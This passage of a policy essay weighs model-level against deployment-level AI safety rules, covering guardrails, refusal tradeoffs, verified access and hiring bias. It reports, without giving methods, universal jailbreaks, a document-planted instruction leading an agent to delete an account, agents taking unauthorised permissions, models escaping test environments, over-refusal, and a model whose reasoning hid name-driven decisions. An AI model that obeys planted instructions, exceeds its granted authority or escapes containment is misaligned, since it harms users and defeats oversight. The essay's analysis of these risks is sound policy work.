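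The condition can also hold when an output is harmful in any context. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, call this content harm, which they define as depending on the output alone. A model can in principle learn to recognise such outputs from labelled examples, and withholding them prevents the harm. Li and Zhao include defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing, and say that disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. That seems too broad. A teacher may want a false news story so that a class can practise spotting one. Disinformation can also be true but misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which posts of this kind contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. Sexual images of children clearly belong in the category, but probably not much else does.

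Finally, a developer may control every context in which its model is used. If it keeps the weights, runs the only product and decides who may use it and for what, it can rule out the dangerous contexts. But it is then also the deployer, and must follow rules about customers and monitoring as well as training. Governing that one company might be enough, but only if regulators examine more than the model's design.

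Outside these cases, a design test cannot be enough to ensure safety if a model that passes it is used both where its output is harmless and where the same output is seriously harmful. For example, the developer of the employer's filter can check how it ranks applicants, but the employer decides whether a low rank leads to a second look or an automatic rejection.

### A million requests for emails

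Suppose, for illustration, that people ask a model for 1,000,000 persuasive emails, and that 1,000 of these requests come from phishers but read just like the rest. A rule based only on the text, without the context, would refuse the same share of honest requests as phishing requests, so it would do no better than refusing at random. To stop 90% of the phishing, the developer would have to refuse 900 phishing requests and 899,100 of the 999,000 honest ones.

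Now suppose the developer can also use information about each account, such as payment details, earlier requests and complaints from recipients, to flag suspicious requests. This flags 90% of the phishers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Refusing the flagged requests stops the same 900 phishing emails but only 9,990 honest ones, a ninetieth as many as before.

| Basis for refusing | Phishing stopped | Phishing missed | Honest requests refused | Honest refusals per phishing email stopped |
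|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | 900 | 100 | 899,100 | 999 |
| Account-level signal | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | about 11 |

The account-level signal is far better, but phishers are so rare that over nine in ten refusals based on it still hit honest customers. For these refusals to hit no more honest requests than phishing ones, the signal would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of honest requests. Refusing on text alone makes sense only if stopping one phishing email is worth losing 999 honest ones, whereas refusing on the account-level signal makes sense if stopping one is worth losing 11.

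Some real phishers reveal their purpose in what they ask for, but because they choose their own words, a text filter mostly catches the careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect investigations of accounts to work better. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and use an attack that has already happened as evidence of the account holder's intent, though some of the emails will have gone out by then. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring works.

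The signal also has to reach someone who can act on it. If the phisher buys access directly, the developer has the account history. If the phisher uses a marketing firm's email tool, the firm has the history and the developer may see only one large customer. If the phisher runs an open-weight model at home, nobody has the history, although the recipient's email provider can still scan the link.

### O'Keefe's reply

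In May 2024 O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with a post called "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property" in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law. O'Keefe thought the essay made several important points and some mistaken ones, and argued that the best place to improve safety is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or setting around it. Choosing between them takes skill, and a blanket statement that excludes either is unhelpful.

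Readers of the essay made similar points in the comments on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. One accused Narayanan and Kapoor of confusing the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot be a safety problem. Another asked about a model that does something malicious without any user asking it to. That question is harder to dismiss after the OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026. A third commenter, who teaches law, observed that governments regulate how companies design aircraft and medicines even though people can misuse those too.

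This reply succeeds against the essay's title, because it shows that some safety problems are in the model and that developers should fix them there. That supports the claim that development rules are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, since O'Keefe also wants some protections in the system and the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training and testing models has some use. They disagree with O'Keefe mainly about how often the model is the right place to fix a safety problem.

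Another commenter thought the objection would be disastrous if true, because every application would then need its own model, at perhaps a hundred million dollars each. That would follow only if deployers could not add the missing protections around a shared model. The commenter doubted that they could, citing AI Dungeon, a text game whose filter for obscene words had worked badly. But a word filter is about the weakest protection a deployer can add, and having a nurse read each answer before the patient does is much stronger.

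### Models that see more context

A more recent reply is that models now have more information to work with. Many can remember earlier conversations, search a user's files and use other software. Schneier on Security notes that they browse the internet, answer emails and make purchases. An assistant that can open the link in a draft email may notice that it leads to a fake login page. A model trained to check could then distinguish the phishing request from the others and refuse it without refusing honest customers.

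This is a weakness in the 2024 argument, at least where users have no reason to hide anything. Context helps much less against adversaries, who can open a new account, withhold the link or invent a respectable purpose. Wybitul criticizes training methods and filters that infer a user's purpose from the conversation, because the user supplies the evidence and can fabricate it. Wybitul proposes that users prove who they are, with an identity check for moderately sensitive topics and an existing biosafety certificate for the most dangerous biology. No one has tested the full scheme, but identity checks already exist and cost less than two dollars per user.

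Models also do not always act on the context they are given. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on situations in which a normally safe action becomes harmful when a new fact emerges. The models often took the action anyway. This failure was 17.4 percentage points more common in safety tasks than in tasks of everyday common sense. Many models failed even though they had correctly predicted the consequences, so more information would not have been enough.

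Li and Zhao argue that, for models that take actions, the missing context is permission. In one test, an AI agent read a document that told it to demonstrate a software feature by deleting user 7731's account. The command was harmful because the person in charge never authorised it, not because deleting an account is harmful in itself. Li and Zhao call an action over-privileged when it uses authority the user has not granted. Even with no attacker present, leading models often took more authority than a task required, and fewer than 15% of requests stayed within the minimum from start to finish.

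Li and Zhao conclude that developers cannot train this kind of safety into a model, and that separate software should check each action against the permissions. "Cannot" may be too strong, since a deployer could write the permissions into the model's instructions. But someone still has to decide what the permissions are, and the hospital, unlike the developer, knows whether its advice service may change a prescription.

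Some developers might use a second model to check whether the first is safe in its context of use. McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of this, because two models with similar training data may miss the same problems.

### Safety margins

Engineers often deal with unknown conditions by building in a safety margin. A lift's cable can hold far more than the lift's rated load, because the manufacturer does not know who will get in. A developer could likewise design for the worst context it can foresee, so that *H(d, c)* stays below *t* in all the others.

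This works for lifts because weight is most of what matters about the passengers. The rating is also a rule about use, and the building's owner has to make sure people follow it. Carmakers have a standard for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear, and analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car.

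General-purpose models have many more possible uses than a motor. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, says they have a "curse of flexibility" and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. That goes too far if it means that no safety margin ever helps. A margin is justified when few honest people need what the model withholds and the potential harm is enormous. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An existing filter already refuses about 0.5% of queries by mistake. A margin is not justified for emails, because almost everyone who asks for one is honest and a single phishing message rarely does catastrophic damage.

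Training the model more cautiously to leave a margin also doesn't prevent the employer from setting the cut-off score too high. The developer can warn against doing so or write a limit into the contract.

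## Built-in guardrails

Developers can build four kinds of guardrails. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests or answer them only in part, screen requests and answers with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), and limit the tools and permissions the model has in use. Filtering the data and training for refusals both change the model's weights, so people who download the weights get their effects. They don't get the classifiers or permission limits, which are part of the service that runs the model.

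| Guardrail | Where it works | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In what the model knows | It stays, though further training may restore the knowledge |
| Trained refusals and partial answers | In how the model responds | They stay at first, but fine-tuning can remove them cheaply |
| Input and output classifiers | In separate software | They are gone unless the new operator installs some |
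| Tool and permission limits | In the accounts and software the model can reach | They are gone, and the new operator sets its own |

A law that required classifiers would therefore have to apply to whoever runs the service. In the running example, that would be the hospital if it downloaded an open-weight model.

### Leaving material out of the training data

A model that never learned dangerous information is harder to misuse than one trained to withhold it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. For the filtered models, they listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and removed documents containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. This screening took less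 than 1% of the computing power used for training.

They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder format, where the model never sees the alternatives side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

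The filter's effect was also hard to undo. It lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on the subject that had been filtered out, over ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless retraining on general encyclopedia text quickly weakened one of those later safeguards but left the filter's effect intact. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore weaken such a safeguard unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting good training material, since the question set and the texts that go with it cost over $200,000 to produce.

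Filtering limits the knowledge a model gains in training, but the model can still use information supplied to it later. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so a filtered model with a search tool needs other protection too. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics, helped with this problem, but none of the defences withstood the strongest attack.

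Filtering also seems better at removing facts than at preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas abusive output, or attempted help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge.

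Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, though the models they tested were small. They removed individual tokens (words or fragments of words) from the training data instead of whole documents. They filtered out medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and in their largest models this slowed learning of it by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. The same filtering would make a model useless for medical work in a hospital.

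It is less certain how long the effect lasts outside these experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not withstand fine-tuning.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skills are harder to leave out. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach them this. The skill came from security material in the general training text and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

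Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, which makes this an unusually clear test of their effect. Each task was to break into software such as the Linux kernel through a recently disclosed flaw, and each version had three attempts per task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

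The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding code, which is what Moonshot's customers want the model to do. O'Brien and colleagues could list words that identify papers on dangerous viruses, but no similar list separates the skill of repairing a program from the skill of attacking it.

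Moonshot did not want an open-weight model to go beyond what the best closed models could already do, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That fits with AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and no open-weight model had reached its level before.

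### Refusals, classifiers and permissions

Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good responses to dangerous requests, then rewards it for responding the same way to new ones. Because the knowledge remains, a few hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently bring it out again, as O'Brien and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work.

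A classifier is separate from the main model and checks a request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. The developer can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, and can run a stricter one for anonymous users than for a hospital.

Permission limits do not depend on the model's judgment. If the hospital's advice service can read the medical guidelines but has no access to prescriptions, nothing a patient types will get it to change one. The limit still works only if the software that enforces it does, and Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026. The hospital also has to decide what the limits are.

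### How well safeguards hold

No developer has made a leading model that reliably resists misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks are getting harder to find in some areas. For biological misuse, the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

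Several hours of expert work will put off most casual users but not a well-funded group, and a technique that took an expert hours to find may take the next person much less time to copy. The gains are also uneven. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary, some kinds of request are much better defended than others, and more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions in July 2026, two withstood the attacks and two failed cheaply, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

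These differences are a good argument for development rules. If some companies can protect their models much better than others, a legislature can make the others catch up, which no customer could do. Companies have sometimes improved their protections without being told to. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes three leading developers that strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would help someone make a biological weapon.

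The 2026 edition is more cautious about what such safeguards can do. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the sustainable-development think tank IISD, says that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace. The edition also calls for stronger critical infrastructure and better ways to respond to new threats, which would help when a guardrail fails.

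### Harmful help and needless refusal

A guardrail can fail by letting an AI system help someone do harm, or by making it refuse someone who would not have done any. Researchers call the second failure over-refusal. It attracts less attention than harmful help, partly because people who are refused usually go elsewhere.

Dual-use requests, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, force developers to trade one error against the other. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking would misuse the answer, *L* the harm to expect if so, and *B* the benefit to an honest person. Answering does more good than refusing when

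(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose misuse would do 10,000 times as much harm as answering an honest person does good. The developer should refuse once more than about one asker in 10,000 is dangerous, even though this turns away nearly 10,000 honest people for each attacker. For a request like the phishing email, where *L* is much smaller, the developer should answer far more readily.

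Nobody knows *p* or *L* precisely, and developers have to guess them for thousands of kinds of request. But the inequality shows two ways to reduce this tradeoff. A developer can change the answer so that it loses more of its value to attackers than to honest users, or learn enough about the people asking to tell which of them are safe to help.

### From refusals to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that changes how the model answers. Earlier models such as o3 were trained to assess the user's intent and then either answer in full or refuse, which made them inconsistent. For example, o3 fully answered one question about setting off fireworks from a distance but refused a differently worded question that asked for the same information.

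GPT-5 instead learned three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without the details that would make it dangerous, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the next stage of training, each response to a safety-related request earned a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the response is and *s* is how well it complies with OpenAI's safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. To take invented numbers, a detailed but dangerous answer might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The question used to be whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Intent still counts in one case, since a user who announces a plan to hurt someone gets a refusal even if the information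 is harmless.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in this part of their training and ran both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The model trained for safe completions was safer on dual-use requests, slightly less safe on openly malicious ones, and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 of the requests. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%; the rest were ties.

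GPT-5's mistakes also tended to be less serious. On 620 requests related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new training probably does not account for the whole improvement.

The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious requests, and much of it probably reflects better-written refusals, since the automatic grader gave a flat refusal the lowest of four marks and a refusal with some safety advice a higher one. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later study, deliberately makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests are refused. This is more pleasant for the user, but a virologist who needs the withheld detail still doesn't get it.

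Some honest users are worse off than before. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the firing details that o3 had supplied and recommended official standards and a licensed technician instead, though the user may well have been a licensed technician. The method works best when an overview is useful and only the detail is dangerous. It does little for the phishing email, which has no safe general version.

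### Access for verified professionals

The other way to ease the trade-off is to find out who is asking. In a verified-access programme, a developer loosens some safeguards for people who prove their identity and profession. This is an obvious fit for cybersecurity, where companies hire testers to break into their networks before criminals do. A tester may need a working attack to show that a flaw is real. A model that refuses to write one protects the company from strangers but also hinders its own tester.

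Suppose one in 1,000 unverified askers is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 verified askers. As before, misuse of a full answer does 10,000 times as much harm as honest use does good. Suppose also that an overview has 60% of the benefit of a full answer and 1% of the harm. The table shows the average net benefit of each response, where 1 is the benefit of a full answer to an honest person.

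| Who is asking | Full answer | Overview | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified user | −9.0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Verified professional | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0 |

Given these invented numbers, the developer should give strangers an overview and verified professionals the full answer. A developer that had to treat everyone alike would either give professionals less than they need or help strangers do serious harm.

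Verification can also be combined with data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dual-use knowledge out of a model's training data, keep it in a separate database and connect the database only for trusted users. The filtered model's ability to use information it is given then becomes an advantage, because it can draw on the database to help those users. This works only while the company keeps control of the model's weights.

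Moonshot gave up that control by choosing open access, so it could not give defenders more than attackers, and the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro apply to both. It argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Many of them would struggle to qualify for a verification programme or might never hear of one.

Restricting access fails if people can get the same ability some other way. AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information, because a tool that an agent can rebuild is hard to restrict. Wybitul's identity checks and biosafety certificates also can't show what someone will do once they have access. For example, a qualified security tester can still attack a network without the owner's permission.

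These programmes are based on the central claim of the context objection, that the right answer can depend on who is asking. They give little support to the view that responsibility should extend to deployers, because a developer can run the checks itself, and a law could require it to, without placing any duty on the hospital or the employer. Such a law would still govern deployment, since testing the model before release would not cover those checks.

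Customers would still have to do some of the checking. If a security firm buys access for 200 employees, only the firm knows which client's network each employee is working on that day.

### Guardrails without context

A developer that knows nothing about its users can still keep some narrow, dangerous knowledge out of a model, block the few outputs that are harmful in any setting, and make misuse slower and more expensive. techUK reports AISI's view that safeguards won't prevent all misuse but may help maintain a gap between some beneficial and malicious uses.

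Guardrails do much less about harms that begin with an ordinary request. When the employer's hiring filter ranks 500 applications, neither the request nor the ranking looks dangerous, so a classifier trained to spot weapons or malware will let both through. It will also miss a wrong dose that the hospital's service gives a patient. The hospital could add its own classifier that stops any answer mentioning a dose and sends it to a nurse. That would probably be a good guardrail, but the developer doesn't know whether a nurse is on duty, so it cannot build the guardrail alone.

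## Bias control

A filter that sorts 500 job applications can consistently rank older applicants lower without any one applicant's rank looking wrong. The pattern appears only when someone compares results across age groups.

A developer can work on bias at three stages. Before training, it can balance the data by collecting more examples of an under-represented group or by giving the existing examples more weight. During training, it can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups' results, so the model learns to narrow the gap as well as to be accurate. After training, it can test the outputs by group, or change only the name on an application and see whether the answer changes. The last two stages require the developer to decide which gap to measure.

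### Three measures that conflict

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, describe three common measures of fairness between groups. In the employer's hiring filter they would be:

- Equal selection rates: the filter passes the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: it wrongly rejects the same share of each group's suitable applicants (the miss rate) and wrongly passes the same share of the unsuitable ones (the false positive rate).
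- Equal precision: among the people it passes, the same share of each group is suitable.

A filter usually cannot satisfy all three measures of fairness at once, though each sounds reasonable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) proved versions of this. Both followed a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims could be true because they used different measures.

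Chouldechova's version needs only a little algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that is truly suitable, *PPV* the precision and *FNR* the miss rate. The filter passes a share *p*(1 − *FNR*) of the group correctly. For each of those people it also passes (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* unsuitable ones. Dividing by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*).

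If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the filter never passes an unsuitable person or never passes a suitable one. The table gives an example with two invented groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and passed | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and passed | 100 | 40 |
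| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable member of group A is four times as likely to pass as an unsuitable member of group B. The employer could remove that difference by passing 160 unsuitable people from group B instead of 40, but precision for group B would then fall to 50%. Equal selection rates would mean passing 500 people from group B, at most 200 of them suitable, so precision for that group could not exceed 40%.

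The difference that matters most depends on the use. In a criminal court, a false positive may keep in jail someone who would not have committed a crime. In hiring, a false positive gives an unsuitable person an interview. The more serious error there is rejecting someone who could have done the job.

The developer also doesn't know *p*, which depends on who applies to a given employer for a given job. Suppose the developer tests the filter on two groups that are each 50% suitable and finds a miss rate and a false positive rate of 20% in both. Precision is then 80% in both groups and the selection rates are equal, so the filter passes on all three measures. An employer then uses it on the applicants in the table. Even if the error rates stay the same, precision for group B falls to 50% and its selection rate to 32%, against 50% for group A. The same model now fails two of the three measures.

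A legislature could require every developer to equalise error rates and accept disparities on other measures. That would settle which measure to use, but the developer could promise equal error rates only for applicants who resemble those in its tests. Employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so even they may have to estimate *p*.

### A fault in the choice of target

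Some biases don't depend on *p*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes a well-known case that predates today's language models. American hospitals were using commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

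The software scored patients by their predicted costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both races, so a developer who tested only the accuracy of those predictions would have missed the bias.

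The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Each hospital could have stopped using the score, but only the manufacturer could change what it predicted for all of them, so the repair belonged in development. However, the researchers found the fault through the score's use, by comparing patients' scores at one hospital with medical records that showed how ill they were.

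### One model for every use

One way to try to avoid bias is to keep race, sex and age out of the data. When married couples complained that Goldman Sachs's Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, the bank replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Anthis and colleagues consider this approach impossible for language models, because the training text is full of such information and models can infer a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary posts. Deleting the information can also spoil the text. For example, if a text says that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, a reader who sees it without the mention of Portugal cannot infer that she spoke the language in Brazil.

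Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot be fair across all its uses, even by one demanding measure. They cite an earlier proof that no useful model performs fairly on every population it might be used on. What a model should ignore also depends on its use. A lender should disregard gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. If a developer made its model ignore pregnancy to protect job applicants, a hospital using the same model would get dangerous advice about medicines.

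If the recruitment firm uses one model to summarise applications and another to rank the summaries, the combined system may be unfair even if each model is guaranteed to be fair on its own. Only someone who can see the whole system can test whether it is fair.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problem, and that they did not measure how far a model could partly satisfy the existing ones. Laws also rarely demand perfect equality. The argument shows that a developer cannot honestly certify a general-purpose model as fair for whatever customers do with it, but it does not establish how much bias the developer can remove.

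### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in any context. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well such instructions worked in hiring. They gave models real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

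The warnings worked with simple prompts, keeping the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates to about two percentage points or less in the four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer would supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

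Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but they remained about as large after it was removed.

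In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name suggested a different race or sex. It never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning, so a recruiter who read that reasoning would not have noticed the name's influence.

These results support the context objection, because the employer writes the details that brought the bias back. They are also a criticism of how developers test, since a developer could try its model with several hundred real careers pages before release, though not with every combination of company, job and instruction. The experiments were limited in that they used 2025 models, left out detailed job descriptions, and did not cover age or disability.

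### Bias that only the developer can repair

Karvonen and Marks also found a repair, and it is good evidence for the reply that some bias is a fault of the model in every use. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations for text about Black and white people, and for text about men and women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that tracks race or sex. They then adjusted each list of activations, *v*, while the model was running:

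*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged. It usually reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

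An employer that buys access through an API cannot make this repair, because it never sees the activations. It can write instructions, but that method failed. A law that made the employer alone responsible for this bias would give the duty to someone unable to carry it out. The developer could make the repair without knowing who the employer was. Karvonen and Marks found their directions with invented examples unrelated to Meta or the other companies in their tests. Anyone running an open-weight model could make the same repair, but few employers have the staff to do it.

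The repair has a narrower aim than the three measures. It makes the model treat the same résumé alike whatever name is on it. Selection rates can still differ widely if one group's résumés show less experience for any reason, including past discrimination. The method also calls for some caution, because Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that earlier attempts to remove a gender direction from word representations mostly hid the bias. Karvonen and Marks checked the models' decisions, which is a better test, but only for the prompts they tried.

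Because the adjustment happens while the model is running, a developer could offer it as a setting that is on for the employer and off for the hospital. That would address much of the concern about one model serving uses with different needs, though the customer would still have to choose the right setting.

### New York's bias audits

New York City holds deployers responsible for bias audits of hiring tools. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers and employment agencies to use certain automated hiring tools unless they have been audited for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability.

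The auditor calculates the selection rate for each group and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply.

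For tools that give scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The auditor reports a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 6/14, or 0.43.

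Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools. *Null Compliance* reported an earlier search that found 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8.

Those ratios may look better than they should, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In the example of 50 men and 40 women, if another 20 women had applied without stating their sex and none had advanced, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often mean a tool's true ratio was below four-fifths. In December 2025 the state comptroller also called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according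 to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

This is a poor record for a rule on deployers, and it supports the argument that a few developers are easier to supervise than many employers. But giving the same audit to developers would not fix its main faults, because a developer doesn't know the employer's cut-off or who will apply. A minimum ratio, a public register and a test at the real cut-off would help more. Colorado's legislature instead wrote duties for both developers and deployers in 2024.

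### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering whether a firm that supplies hiring software shares responsibility with the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, which is in a similar position to the recruitment-software firm in the running example. He claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in July 2024.

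Judge Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The case now rests on disparate impact, the theory that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treats Workday's AI as a single policy affecting all of them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations.

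Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin let most of the later additions to the lawsuit stand, including a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

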